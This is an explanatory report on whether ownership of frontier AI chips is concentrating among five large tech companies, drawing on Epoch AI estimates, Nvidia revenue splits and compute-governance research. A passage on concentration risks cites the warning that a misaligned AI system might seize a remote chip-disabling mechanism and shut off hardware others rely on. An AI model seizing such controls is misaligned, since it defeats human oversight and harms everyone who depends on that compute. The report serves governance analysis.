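# Is control of frontier AI compute concentrating or spreading?

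## What is frontier compute, and why does it matter who holds it?

Frontier compute is the computing power that companies use to build and run the most capable AI models. It consists of specialized chips, installed by the thousand in large data centers. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle own most of the world's stock of these chips. Specialist cloud companies, governments that want capacity at home, Gulf states and Chinese firms are buying them too. Whether the five companies' share is growing or shrinking matters for competition. It also matters for safety, because whoever runs the chips decides, within the law, who may use them, and can switch them off.

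### Why frontier AI needs so many chips

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the arithmetic of neural networks. Nvidia's GPUs are the best known, and others include Google's TPU, Amazon's Trainium and Huawei's Ascend. Developers use these chips first for training, in which a model learns from a huge body of data by adjusting its internal numbers, and then for inference, in which the finished model answers requests.

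Training a frontier model takes too much arithmetic for a small machine. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-4 took 2 × 10²⁵ operations. It assumes that an H100, the Nvidia chip that has become the industry's yardstick, sustains about 30% of its peak of 990 trillion operations per second. At that rate, one H100 would need more than 2,100 years to train GPT-4. About 8,500 of them would need three months, provided fast connections let them work as a single machine. After 2010, the computing power used to train notable models doubled roughly every six months, while the amount a dollar buys doubled every two years or more, so developers made up the difference by buying more chips.

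Inference with one copy of a trained model may need only a few dozen chips, but a popular product runs many copies at once. OpenAI serves around one billion users, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Sastry and colleagues judged in 2024 that most AI compute already went to inference.

### Why chips are easier to govern than software

That same paper gave the argument for governing AI through its hardware its standard form. Its nineteen authors included several employees of OpenAI, one of the companies with the most at stake. The paper begins with the ingredients of AI, which are data, algorithms and compute. Anyone who obtains a published algorithm or a leaked model can copy it at almost no cost, and the copy works as well as the original. The US government tried in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed. A chip can't be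 copied this way, and while one user's program occupies it, nobody else can use that capacity.

Sastry and colleagues derive four properties of compute from this. It is detectable because large clusters take up space and use a lot of power. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling, and it needs a large building, permits and a grid connection. Compute is excludable because whoever possesses the chips controls users' network access to them and can, as a last resort, cut the power. It is quantifiable, unlike research talent, because chips can be counted and have published specifications. It is concentrated because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes the large majority of advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds.

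"Concentrated" here refers to the supply chain, which can stay narrow even when the finished chips go to thousands of buyers. Elsewhere the paper describes control over computation as "fairly widely distributed", although it also notes that a few cloud companies dominate the large data centers outside China. If ownership spread further, the fourth property would still hold, but a regulator would have to deal with more organizations.

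The paper acknowledges that the other properties have limits. An operator could hide a data center underground or inside another industrial site, and observers can learn little about what even a visible one is running. As algorithms improve, any given capability needs less compute each year and may eventually run on hardware too modest to attract attention. The argument holds best for the most capable models, as long as they continue to need more compute.

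### Counting in H100-equivalents

A plain count of chips misleads, since a new chip can do several times the work of an old one. Epoch AI therefore converts every chip into H100-equivalents, or H100e. The conversion uses 8-bit operations, which are calculations on coarse numbers of eight binary digits each:

H100e = number of chips × (the chip's peak 8-bit operations per second ÷ the H100's)

Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, so one million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100 equivalents (H100e). A total of one million H100e could therefore be one million H100s or about 435,000 TPUv7s. If a chip doesn't support 8-bit arithmetic, Epoch AI uses its 16-bit speed instead.

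Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimates that the world had more than 15 million H100e by this measure. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported in January 2026 that this hardware needs over 10 gigawatts of power, roughly twice what New York City consumes. The total is a stock, the amount held at one date, while the amount buyers add in a quarter or a year is a flow. A company can take a large share of this year's flow and still hold a small share of the stock.

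The unit measures theoretical peak speed and leaves out memory, networking and workload. A chip computes nothing while it waits for data from memory. 20,000 chips in one tightly connected cluster count the same as 20,000 scattered across a hundred buildings, although only the cluster is well suited to training a frontier model. Meta and Google use many of their chips to choose posts and advertisements, and those chips count the same as chips that train a chatbot.

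Epoch AI's count can also include chips weeks or months before anyone turns them on. Epoch works mainly from the revenue that chip vendors report, and vendors book revenue when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a company that assembles servers.

### Who holds the chips

The largest owners are the hyperscalers, which here means Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle. The top-five share is their combined percentage of the world's AI computing power. Neoclouds are younger companies whose main business is renting out AI chips. CoreWeave is the largest, followed by firms such as Nebius, Nscale and Lambda. Epoch AI believes there are at least dozens more.

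A sovereign AI program is a government-backed effort to give a country its own AI capacity. Epoch AI estimates that such programs made up around 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, but companies seem to own most of the chips. Governments get different degrees of control for their backing. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) describes a range from full domestic control to managed interdependence with foreign providers. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* lists Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon's cloud division and OpenAI among the providers that now sell sovereignty as a product.

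Frontier labs, which develop the most capable models, use the most frontier compute, but most of them own few chips. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the chips they use. Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs use their parent companies' chips but share them with the parents' other businesses. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, was the exception before SpaceX acquired it, because it owned most of the chips it used.

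The last group is Chinese firms. Epoch AI puts companies based in mainland China in a single category, which does not imply that the Chinese state owns the chips. It estimates smuggled Nvidia chips separately.

These groups overlap. A neocloud can own the chips in a sovereign program and rent them to a frontier lab, so the same chips can be counted as a gain for neoclouds, governments and labs.

### Owner, operator, user, state

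Distinguishing four layers of control clears up much of the confusion about who holds compute. The owner has title to the chips. The operator runs the data center or sells the cloud service. The user decides what the chips compute. The state with jurisdiction can give legally binding orders to one or more of the others.

Suppose a data center in Norway contains 20,000 H100s. A Singaporean investment company owns the chips, an American cloud company operates the site, and a Canadian AI developer rents all of the chips. Each part of this arrangement is ordinary. The Singaporean company can sell the chips or decline to renew the contract, but it may not know what is running on them. The American company can close the developer's account. The Canadian developer chooses whether to train a model or serve one. The Norwegian government can send officials to the site. A table of chip owners would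 list the hardware under Singapore, although the Singaporean company has perhaps the least control of the four over what the chips do on a given day.

Norway's claim rests on the territorial principle, under which a state has authority over conduct on its soil. The United States also has a claim under the nationality principle, which lets a state regulate its own companies abroad. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) estimates how often that second claim might apply. It found that US companies operated 18% of 775 existing and planned data center projects outside the United States, or 48% when weighted by investment. These figures are rough because the data stop in the third quarter of 2024, investment is used as a proxy for computing power, and the researchers could not identify an operator for over half of the projects. They still show that a data center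 on a country's own soil may also be subject to another government's authority.

A legal claim is also weaker than control. Richardson and colleagues point out that the outcome depends on a state's power to enforce its orders, the company's cooperation and existing international agreements. If Norway and the United States gave the American operator contradictory instructions, a map of jurisdictions would not show which government it would obey.

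### What it takes to control a chip

The legitimate compute base consists of the AI chips held by identifiable organizations that answer to the law of some state. It includes Alibaba's chips as well as Amazon's, since "legitimate" here refers to legal accountability, not good conduct. It excludes chips whose holders nobody can identify, and the number of these is uncertain. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes from Epoch AI's data that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner, though some of them presumably belong to respectable companies too small for an outside researcher to have listed.

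Controllability is how far someone with lawful authority can direct what happens on these chips. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) uses a similar idea, reducing sovereignty to operational control, which is the ability to observe a system, make and validate decisions, and act on them. For AI chips, controllability depends on four tests: whether the location is known, whether the user is known, whether the user can be refused, and whether the workload can be stopped.

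The location of chips is harder to trace than their ownership. Of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide (a count of physical chips, so not comparable with the H100e total), Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to an owning company, but the facilities it had identified housed only 15%. It was looking for large sites, so a more thorough search would find more. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably detect facilities above about 10 megawatts. They would detect the Norwegian hall but might miss a site a tenth of its size.

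Finding out who uses compute mostly means asking the company that operates it. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Heim, Fist and colleagues, argues that cloud companies could keep records on their customers, verify what they do and enforce rules against them, much as banks do to prevent money laundering. Providers already have billing records and basic technical data, from which they could probably tell large-scale training from inference and work out how much compute a customer has used. Without access to the customer's own code and data, they could not tell what data went into a model or whether the developer had run a particular safety evaluation. Microsoft also rents some capacity from neoclouds and resells it to its own customers, so the neocloud's records may show only Microsoft as the customer.

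An operator can refuse a separate company by closing its account, but refusal is less straightforward when the operator and user belong to the same company, as when Google supplies Google DeepMind. Heim and colleagues want the same duties to apply inside a company, so that a developer cannot avoid them by calling its use internal.

An operator can stop a workload by cutting the power to every chip in a facility from a single point, but this also stops everyone else's work in the building. If someone has already copied the model, it can start again on other machines.

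### Two claims about concentration

Concentration of compute matters for safety if a developer loses control of a dangerous AI system or an attacker steals one. The first claim is that having a few accountable holders would then be an advantage. Sastry and colleagues expect that as computing gets cheaper, chips that regulators can't practically reach will be able to do more, some of it possibly dangerous. They propose using the larger, more governable share of compute for defense, such as cybersecurity and protection against biological threats. If a handful of companies hold that share, a government knows which ones to contact. Those companies can refuse service to the attacker and free up capacity for the defenders on a scale that hundreds of small operators would struggle to coordinate.

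According to the second claim, the defenders would lose much of that resource if one of the same few holders failed. A company with a fifth of the world's AI compute could lose the use of all of it at once through sabotage, a compromised control system or a political order. Mechanisms for controlling compute can add to the risk. Sastry and colleagues warn that if chips could be disabled remotely, malicious actors or even a misaligned AI system might seize the mechanism and turn off hardware that others rely on. They also warn that powerful interests, including corporations, may try to capture whatever authority decides how the compute is used.

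## Did the largest owners' share rise or fall up to the end of 2025?

The share of the five largest owners rose. Epoch AI estimates that Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle owned 63% of the world's AI computing power in the first quarter of 2024 and 71% in the fourth quarter of 2025. The estimates end there because Epoch AI had not finalized its figures for the first quarter of 2026.

Epoch AI's estimates of quarterly chip sales add up to about 2.5 million H100e by March 2024, and the stock had reached about 20 million by the end of 2025. On these figures, the five companies acquired about 72% of the compute added in between. Those additions make up seven-eighths of the stock, so the companies' 71% share mostly reflects purchases after March 2024.

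An earlier edition of the same data gave lower numbers. In its newsletter, Epoch AI put the share at about two-thirds, up from about 60% at the start of 2024. The difference is probably due to double counting. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records under April 15 that Oracle's Nvidia chips had been counted under both Oracle and "Other" owners, which inflated the world total by around 1 million H100e, or 5%. Correcting the total from 21 million to 20 million H100e raises the five companies' share, at 14.2 million, from 68% to 71%. A 5% cut in the total would also raise the starting figure from 60% to 63%.

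Epoch AI doesn't connect the correction to the new percentages, but the dates are consistent with a link. On April 10, Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026) reported the five companies' share as "more than 60%". It was covering Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), which is dated April 6 but now reads "over 70%", which suggests that someone updated it later. The correction raised the figures at both the start and end of the period, so it barely changed the size of the rise.

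### How Epoch AI makes the estimate

Few owners publish a count of their chips. Chip companies mostly don't disclose exact sales either, according to *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025). Epoch AI therefore has to work out how many chips exist before it can estimate who owns them.

Epoch AI uses revenue and prices to estimate how many chips Nvidia sold. For the first quarter of 2025, it estimates sales of 521,000 B200s, a Blackwell-generation chip, at about $37,000 each, for a total of $19.3 billion. A B200 counts as about two and a half H100s, so these chips added 1.3 million H100 equivalents (H100e). Because the prices are uncertain, the true figure could plausibly be between 1.1 million and 1.5 million.

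The next step is to allocate the chips to owners. This is easy for in-house chips. Epoch AI assigns all TPUs to Google and all Trainium chips to Amazon. Nvidia's chips are harder to allocate because Nvidia has many customers and rarely names them. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the main evidence is what Nvidia tells investors about its data center revenue. Nvidia said that cloud providers accounted for roughly 45% of that revenue in the quarter ending July 2024, and that large cloud providers accounted for about 50% in most later quarters.

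Analysts' estimates help divide that revenue among companies. Bloomberg's analysts estimated in January 2025 that Microsoft accounted for 19% of Nvidia's total revenue, Meta for 9.3%, Amazon for 7.5% and Google for 5.6%. Omdia, a research firm, estimated that Microsoft bought 485,000 Nvidia AI chips in 2024, more than twice as many as Meta. Epoch AI averages such estimates and converts them into shares of data center revenue, which made up about 88% of Nvidia's sales in 2024. For example, Meta's 9.5% of total revenue becomes 11% of data center revenue.

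Epoch AI estimated that Meta's share of Nvidia's data center revenue rose from 11% to about 13% in 2025. It thought an unchanged share was unlikely because Nvidia hardware would then have made up a shrinking part of Meta's capital spending in a year when AI was presumably driving that spending up. Its other estimates for 2025 were 21% for Microsoft, about 9% each for Amazon and Google, and 7% to 8% for Oracle.

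A share of revenue is not quite a share of chips, since the largest buyers pay less. SemiAnalysis, another research firm, reports that hyperscalers get servers for 5% to 10% less than neoclouds do. If *h* is the hyperscalers' share of the market and *d* is their discount, Epoch AI multiplies their chip counts by:

(1 − *h* × *d*) ÷ (1 − *d*)

If the hyperscalers have half the market and get a 10% discount, they would have about 6% more chips than their share of revenue implies (0.95 ÷ 0.90 ≈ 1.06).

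The last step is a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks a value for each uncertain quantity from a plausible range, calculates how much each company owns, and repeats this many times. The median result is the headline figure, and the 5th and 95th percentiles are the ends of the confidence interval. Epoch AI warns in its *FAQ* against comparing two companies' intervals as though they were independent. If Nvidia sold more chips than Epoch AI thinks, Microsoft and Meta both own more of them. Their intervals could therefore overlap even if there were little doubt about which company was ahead.

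### Who owned what

The table shows compute ownership at the end of 2025. The figures for the five largest owners are rounded and come from Epoch AI, as reported by Network World. The percentages are based on an assumed world total of 20 million H100e.

| Owner | Million H100e | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Google | About 5 | 25% |
| Microsoft | Just under 3.5 | 17% |
| Amazon | About 2.5 | 12.5% |
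| Meta | About 2.25 | 11% |
| Oracle | Just over 1 | 5% |
| **Top five** | **About 14.2** | **71%** |
| Chinese companies, official purchases | Just over 1 | 5% |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 | 4% |
| xAI | 0.55 | 3% |
| All others | About 3.3 | 17% |

Google leads because of its own chips. TPUs provide around three-quarters of its compute, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world’s compute?*, while the other four rely mainly on Nvidia. (Network World describes Amazon's compute as split between AMD chips and Trainium. That looks like a slip for Nvidia and Trainium, since Epoch AI knows of no major purchase of AMD's AI chips by Amazon.)

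The estimates vary in precision. Epoch AI's central estimate for Google's TPUs is almost 4 million H100e, with an interval of 3.1 million to 4.5 million. CoreWeave's interval is much narrower, at 0.81 million to 0.87 million, because the company regularly reports how much power its data centers have. The "all others" row is the remainder, which includes dozens of neoclouds, research laboratories and an uncertain number of chips smuggled into China.

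Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl index, which is the sum of the squares of every owner's percentage share. It runs from close to zero, when there are many tiny owners, to 10,000, when there is only one. The five largest owners contribute:

25² + 17.5² + 12.5² + 11.25² + 5² ≈ 1,240

Adding CoreWeave and xAI brings the index to about 1,265. CoreWeave is probably the sixth-largest owner of Nvidia compute, so no remaining owner should hold more than its 4%. Even if a handful of them held nearly that much, and all Chinese companies counted as one owner, the index would reach only about 1,365.

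The 2023 US merger guidelines classify a market as highly concentrated if its index is above 1,800, and US antitrust agencies generally consider 1,000 to 1,800 moderately concentrated. Chip ownership has an index of 1,265, which is in the lower half of the moderate range and is about what eight owners of equal size would produce.

Squaring the shares gives most weight to a single dominant owner, and Google has only a quarter of the total, so the index can be low even though five companies hold 71%. The guidelines also concern competition for customers, which chip ownership measures poorly. Meta has no cloud business, and Google keeps part of its compute for itself, so the market for rented AI chips could be more or less concentrated than the ownership shown in the table.

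### What drove the rise

The five companies could have gained share by making more chips of their own or by buying a larger part of what Nvidia and other vendors sell. A simple formula separates the two:

top-five share = *c* + (1 − *c*) × *m*

Here *c* is the share of the world's compute that comes from Google's and Amazon's in-house chips, all of which the top five own, and *m* is the top five's share of the remaining chips, most of which are Nvidia's.

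In the first quarter of 2024, in-house chips made up about 18% of the stock in Epoch AI's sales estimates. For the top-five share to be 63%, the five companies must have owned about 55% of the rest. By the end of 2025, Google had almost 4 million H100e of TPUs and Amazon had a little over 1 million of its own chips, so the in-house share had risen to about 25%. For the top-five share to be 71%, the five must then have owned about 61% of the rest, which is close to Epoch AI's separate estimate that they own around 60% of all Nvidia compute.

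If the five companies' share of the chips sold by Nvidia and the smaller vendors had stayed at 55%, the growth of in-house chips alone would have raised their total share from 63% to about 66%. The other five points came from owning a larger share of the chips those vendors sold. This split is approximate because the in-house contribution ranges from about two to four points across the interval for Google's TPUs.

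The gain in Nvidia chips could reverse more easily than the gain in chips designed in-house, because it depends on who places the largest orders each quarter, and Nvidia has many other customers. Competitors can't buy TPUs that Google doesn't want to sell, so the in-house gain lasts as long as Google and Amazon keep their chips. But Google is about to part with some of them. Anthropic ordered $21 billion worth of TPUs for itself in late 2025 and early 2026, and once it receives them, Epoch AI can no longer assign every TPU to Google.

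Epoch AI also leaves out the chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves. It says both companies make far fewer than Google or Amazon, although Meta has deployed hundreds of thousands. Including these chips would raise the top-five share slightly.

### How firm the finding is

The weakest point is the wording of Nvidia's disclosures. Nvidia's regulatory filings give the revenue shares of its largest direct customers without naming them, and many of those customers are server makers that pass the chips on to others. Epoch AI relies instead on Nvidia's looser statements about "large cloud service providers", which it takes to mean Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle, but not Meta, which doesn't sell cloud services. Nvidia said this group accounted for about half of its data center revenue for most of 2025. Adding Meta would bring the share to roughly 60%.

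If Nvidia was already including Meta, the five companies' share of its sales was closer to 50%. Most of the five-point gain from purchased chips would then disappear, but the gain of about three points from in-house chips would remain.

A later statement by Nvidia supports Epoch AI's reading. Nvidia said that hyperscalers made up slightly over 50% of data center revenue in the quarter ending January 2026, and its chief financial officer explained that this meant the top five. Nvidia also said that its other customers had led the quarter's growth, which means that the hyperscalers' share had fallen. Their share must therefore have been higher before, as Epoch AI had assumed, though Nvidia didn't say how much higher. Epoch AI put the five companies' combined share at 53% for that quarter. The quarter includes the last few weeks of 2025, so their share of Nvidia's sales was already declining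 by the end of the year.

The analysts' estimates are also old. The latest company-by-company breakdown that Epoch AI cites dates from January 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia shipped almost three times as much computing power in 2025 as in 2024. The estimates for most of the stock are therefore extrapolated. This is a bigger problem for the individual rows of the table than for the top-five share, which would not change if some of Amazon's chips were mistakenly counted as Google's.

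Delivery lags are a smaller concern because they affect other buyers as well as hyperscalers, and a delay common to everyone changes the total more than the shares.

The largest owners' share depends partly on how jointly owned data centers are counted. Epoch AI tries to describe who controls compute, and it assigns chips informally, without strict legal or financial criteria. It credits xAI with all of Colossus 2, a data center in the Memphis area that xAI owns jointly with outside investors. It will face the same choice with Hyperion, a site that Meta is developing. As such arrangements spread, counting only legal title could give the largest companies a smaller share, but it would be a worse measure of who can decide what the chips are used for.

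The starting share of 63% in early 2024 is affected by gaps in the early sales data. Epoch AI's estimates cover TPUs only from late 2022 and Amazon's chips only from 2024. Any older chips missing from these two lines belong to the top five, so their true share may have been higher. If the missing chips came to 100,000 H100e, the starting share would be about 64%. Huawei chips sold before 2024 are also missing, and adding them would lower the share. Epoch AI judges the overall gap in coverage to be small.

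Epoch AI has also revised its estimates considerably in a short time. According to the *Changelog* (2026) for its sales data, the January 2026 update raised the estimated computing power of all TPUs by 36%. In March, Epoch cut its estimate for Trainium2, Amazon's main AI chip, from about 2.5 million units to 1.4 million. That removed roughly 700,000 H100e from Amazon's total and lowered the top-five share by about one point. The eight-point rise in that share is large compared with this revision, so the direction of the trend seems fairly secure up to late 2025. The exact size of the rise depends heavily on what Nvidia meant by a large cloud provider.

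Data center capacity for all kinds of computing has also become more concentrated. Hyperscale operators now have 48% of it worldwide, according to Synergy Research Group figures reported by Network World, while the share in companies' own on-premises facilities has fallen from 56% in 2018 to 32%.

### Counting clusters instead of sales

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) uses a database of individual AI supercomputers, which are large groups of chips that work together, to compare countries by the combined performance of the systems located in each. It finds that the United Kingdom, Germany and Japan, all traditional supercomputing powers, now play only marginal roles, and attributes this to the dominance of large US companies in AI development and computing. Public money paid for many of the older scientific machines, so the change in geography probably also reflects a move from public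 to private owners.

This broadly agrees with Epoch AI's finding, but the two datasets measure different things. A sales estimate includes every chip a vendor sold, even if nobody knows where it went, while a database of supercomputers includes only the systems researchers have identified. The database therefore overrepresents companies that build a few enormous sites.

Oracle owned about twice as much compute as xAI at the end of 2025, but someone who knew only about their sites in Memphis and Abilene, Texas, would have concluded that xAI owned more. Nearly all of xAI's 550,000 H100e were in two well-known data centers near Memphis. Oracle's largest site, in Abilene, had only about 250,000 H100e in September, which Epoch AI estimates was around half of what Oracle had bought in the first nine months of the year.

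Timing can also make the two kinds of dataset differ, because a researcher looking for working supercomputers may not find a chip until months after it is sold. The stock grew so fast in 2025 that even a short delay leaves out a lot of hardware.

The datasets also assign the same chips to different countries. If Microsoft builds a data center in Japan, a count by location adds its chips to Japan's share, while a count by owner adds them to the share of Microsoft, an American company. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* notes that its country figures also don't show who uses the systems, since many are available remotely through cloud services.

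## Did the trend turn in 2026, and where is the share heading?

The five companies' share of the world's AI compute probably fell in 2026, after rising through 2024 and 2025. No complete count of owners exists yet for 2026, so the evidence comes from who is getting new chips. Nvidia's accounts suggest that the five bought about half of the data center hardware it sold in the first half of the year. To keep the 71% share they held at the end of 2025, they would need the chips they make themselves to supply roughly half of all new compute.

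### Who bought Nvidia's chips

In May 2026, Nvidia began splitting its data center revenue into two categories, hyperscale and ACIE (AI clouds, industrial and enterprise). On its *Q1 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), it defined hyperscale as the public clouds and the largest consumer internet companies. ACIE covers everything else, including neoclouds, sovereign programs and businesses that run their own chips. Nvidia published the split for every quarter back to early 2024. In August, it moved one company from ACIE to hyperscale and revised the earlier quarters to match.

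The table gives revenue in billions of dollars from the August version, and the last column gives the hyperscale share from the May version. The final row uses figures from Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026).

| Quarter ending | Data center | Hyperscale | ACIE | Hyperscale share, August version | Hyperscale share, May version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
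| April 2024 | 22.6 | 10.9 | 11.6 | 48% | 47% |
| July 2024 | 26.3 | 13.4 | 12.9 | 51% | 40% |
| October 2024 | 30.8 | 15.6 | 15.1 | 51% | 44% |
| January 2025 | 35.6 | 19.9 | 15.6 | 56% | 54% |
| April 2025 | 39.1 | 22.3 | 16.9 | 57% | 45% |
| July 2025 | 41.1 | 24.2 | 16.9 | 59% | 58% |
| October 2025 | 51.2 | 35.1 | 16.1 | 69% | 59% |
| January 2026 | 62.3 | 42.2 | 20.1 | 68% | 54% |
| April 2026 | 75.2 | 43.1 | 32.2 | 57% | 50% |
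| July 2026 | 89.0 | 48.7 | 40.3 | 55% | – |
| October 2026 | 107.6 | 60.1 | 47.5 | 56% | – |

In the August version, the hyperscale share peaked at 69% in October 2025, stayed almost as high the next quarter, and then dropped by more than ten points. ACIE customers provided $12.1 billion of the $12.9 billion in growth in the April 2026 quarter. That was already most of the growth, though Tunguz, a venture investor, describes the following quarter as the first in which these customers provided most of it.

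The yearly growth rates exaggerate the change because they are measured from near the hyperscalers' peak. Tom's Hardware reports that ACIE revenue grew 195% in the year to October 2026, compared with 71% for hyperscale. Between July and October 2025, however, hyperscale revenue had risen 45% while ACIE revenue fell from $16.9 billion to $16.1 billion. If ACIE had kept its July 2025 share of 41% for one more quarter, its revenue would have grown about 125% over the following year. From July 2025 to July 2026, the hyperscale share fell by only four points.

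In the latest quarter, from July to October 2026, ACIE's share fell from about 45% to 44%, although it was far higher than a year earlier (Libnanews, 2026).

### The company that Nvidia moved

The difference between the two versions of the series is what the moved company spent. It spent $285 million in the July 2025 quarter, then $4.8 billion in the October quarter, $8.4 billion in the January 2026 quarter and $5.2 billion in the April quarter. None of the five largest owners fits that pattern. Even Oracle, the smallest of them, accounted for 7% to 8% of Nvidia's data center revenue in 2025 by Epoch AI's estimate, which would be about $3 billion in a quarter the size of July 2025's.

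Nvidia hasn't named the company, according to Benzinga (2026). Channelchek's *Nvidia’s Quiet Growth Engine Is Now Orbiting the Earth* reports that Gene Munster, an investor at Deepwater Asset Management, thinks it is SpaceX. That would fit Nvidia's explanation that the company's business model had changed. SpaceX bought chips mainly to develop its own models until it began selling capacity at its Colossus site to Anthropic, under an agreement IDC (2026) described in May.

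The revenue figures fit less well with SpaceX being the company Nvidia moved. Munster estimated that SpaceX accounted for about 3% of Nvidia's revenue in the April 2026 quarter, or $2.4 billion. The moved company accounted for more than 6%, so either his estimate is too low or Nvidia moved a different company.

For the five largest owners, the May version is the better guide because it leaves this company out. In that version, hyperscale is 59% of data center revenue in October 2025, 54% in January 2026 and 50% in April. This is consistent with Nvidia's statement in February that hyperscalers made up slightly over half of data center revenue, which would be hard to reconcile with 68%. For the July quarter, Munster estimated SpaceX at 5% of Nvidia's revenue, or $4.8 billion. Subtracting that from hyperscale leaves 49%. If the moved company bought twice as much, as the April figures might suggest,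 44% would remain.

### A lower starting point

Nvidia's split also casts some doubt on the 71%. Epoch AI assumed that the five companies accounted for about 60% of Nvidia's data center revenue in 2025. In the May version, all of hyperscale accounts for 54.5% in the four quarters ending January 2026, up from 47% in the previous four, and that line may include other companies too. Hyperscalers' share did rise in 2025, as Epoch AI thought, but from a lower level than it thought.

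Nvidia's figures, adjusted for hyperscalers' discounts, suggest that the five owned about 55% of the chips designed by outside vendors at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's estimates imply about 61%. Using Nvidia's figure would reduce the five's share of the whole stock from 71% to around 66%.

Epoch AI could still be right about who controls the chips, because Nvidia may record chips in jointly owned data centers under a different customer. But if the share started at 66%, a fall in 2026 would be smaller and harder to detect.

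### What Nvidia's split leaves out

Nvidia has a reason to want ACIE to look large. Gizmodo's *Nvidia wants to decouple its reputation from Meta Amazon Google and Microsoft* calls the category a catch-all and suggests that Nvidia created it to convince investors that its revenue was becoming more diverse. But the August revision worked against that aim by raising the hyperscale share for April from 50% to 57%.

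A bigger problem is that hyperscalers use some of the chips in ACIE. On Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), chief financial officer Colette Kress attributed part of ACIE's growth to hyperscalers buying capacity from others to supplement their own. The neocloud still owns those chips, so they belong outside the five in a count of owners, but they aren't evidence of customers independent of the five.

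According to Rallies' *Google Signs $920M Monthly Deal for 110,000 Nvidia GPUs*, Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for about 110,000 GPUs in Memphis from October 2026 to June 2029, or about $30 billion in total. These chips count toward SpaceX's share if compute is measured by owner, but toward the share of Google or its cloud customers if it is measured by user.

Revenue is also an imperfect measure of computing power. Nvidia's data center revenue includes networking equipment and general-purpose processors, and it combines several generations of accelerators. Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, brought in nearly $20 billion in the October 2026 quarter. If a dollar buys more operations on the newer chips, the buyers who get them first gain a larger share of compute than their share of revenue.

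The largest omission is chips sourced from elsewhere than Nvidia. If Amazon replaces an Nvidia order with an equal amount of Trainium compute, the hyperscale share of Nvidia's revenue falls while Amazon's share of the world's compute stays the same. Such substitution could explain some of the decline in 2026. But Amazon hasn't stopped buying from Nvidia. Kress said in August that its cloud division would deploy another two million Nvidia GPUs over two years. Even if each were only as fast as a B200, they would amount to five million H100e, or twice the compute Amazon owned at the end of 2025.

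### How many in-house chips are going to outside owners?

Unlike Nvidia, Google and Amazon don't publish quarterly figures for their chips, TPUs and Trainium, so the 2026 volumes are uncertain. These chips made up about a quarter of the world's stock at the end of 2025. A similar share of 2026 additions is a reasonable first guess, but it could easily be wrong because both companies are spending much more and have reasons to depend less on Nvidia.

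Google has also begun to sell some of its chips. Techzine's *Quarterly results* (2026) reported in April that Google Cloud would supply TPUs to some customers. The largest known buyer is Anthropic, which placed a $21 billion order. Nobody has published how many chips the order covers. At the early 2025 price of Nvidia's B200, about $15,000 per H100e, $21 billion would buy 1.4 million H100e, or 7% of the world's stock at the end of 2025. The true figure would be higher if TPUs cost less than B200s for the same speed, and lower if much of the money pays for racks and cables.

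Google's outside sales reduce the five's share, and chips designed by the labs would too, but neither effect can be seen in Nvidia's accounts. An analyst on Nvidia's August call said that OpenAI and Anthropic were both designing their own chips, and that OpenAI claimed its Jalapeño chip was better than Blackwell.

### From new purchases to the total

The effect of a year's purchases on the five's share of the stock depends on three numbers. Let *s* be their share at the start of the year, *g* the factor by which the world's stock grows, and *f* their share of what buyers add. If the stock starts at 1, the five own *s* of it. Buyers add *g* − 1 during the year, of which the five take *f* × (*g* − 1). Their new share is what they own divided by the new total:

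new share = (*s* + (*g* − 1) × *f*) ÷ *g*

Subtracting *s* gives the change:

change = (*f* − *s*) × (*g* − 1) ÷ *g*

The share falls only if *f* is less than *s*. The term (*g* − 1) ÷ *g* is the fraction of the year-end stock that is new, so faster growth moves the share toward *f* faster. The formula leaves out chips that wear out. If all owners retire old chips at the same rate, the share moves toward *f* a little faster than the formula gives.

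Suppose that the stock grows by a factor of 2.5 in 2026, from 20 million to 50 million H100e. That would be slower than the recent pace, since the stock grew eightfold in the 21 months to the end of 2025. If the five take 62% of the additions, their share falls from 71% to about 66%:

(0.71 + 1.5 × 0.62) ÷ 2.5 = 0.656

If they take 75%, it rises to 73%:

(0.71 + 1.5 × 0.75) ÷ 2.5 = 0.734

The lower value of *f* is closer to the evidence for 2026. The five accounted for about 50% of Nvidia's data center revenue in the first half of the year, which means about 52% of its chips after allowing for their discounts. Suppose that they bought the same share of chips from other vendors, that in-house chips made up 25% of all new compute, and that outside buyers took a tenth of those, as they would if half of Anthropic's order arrived in 2026. Then:

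*f* = 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.52 ≈ 0.62

With these purchases, the five would need in-house chips to make up half of all new compute to keep a 71% share. If they started the year at 66%, in-house chips would need to make up only 37% to keep their share steady, and an *f* of 62% would lower it by only about two points. A fall in their share in 2026 is therefore likely but unconfirmed, and a large increase in TPU production could have prevented it.

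### What the five plan to spend

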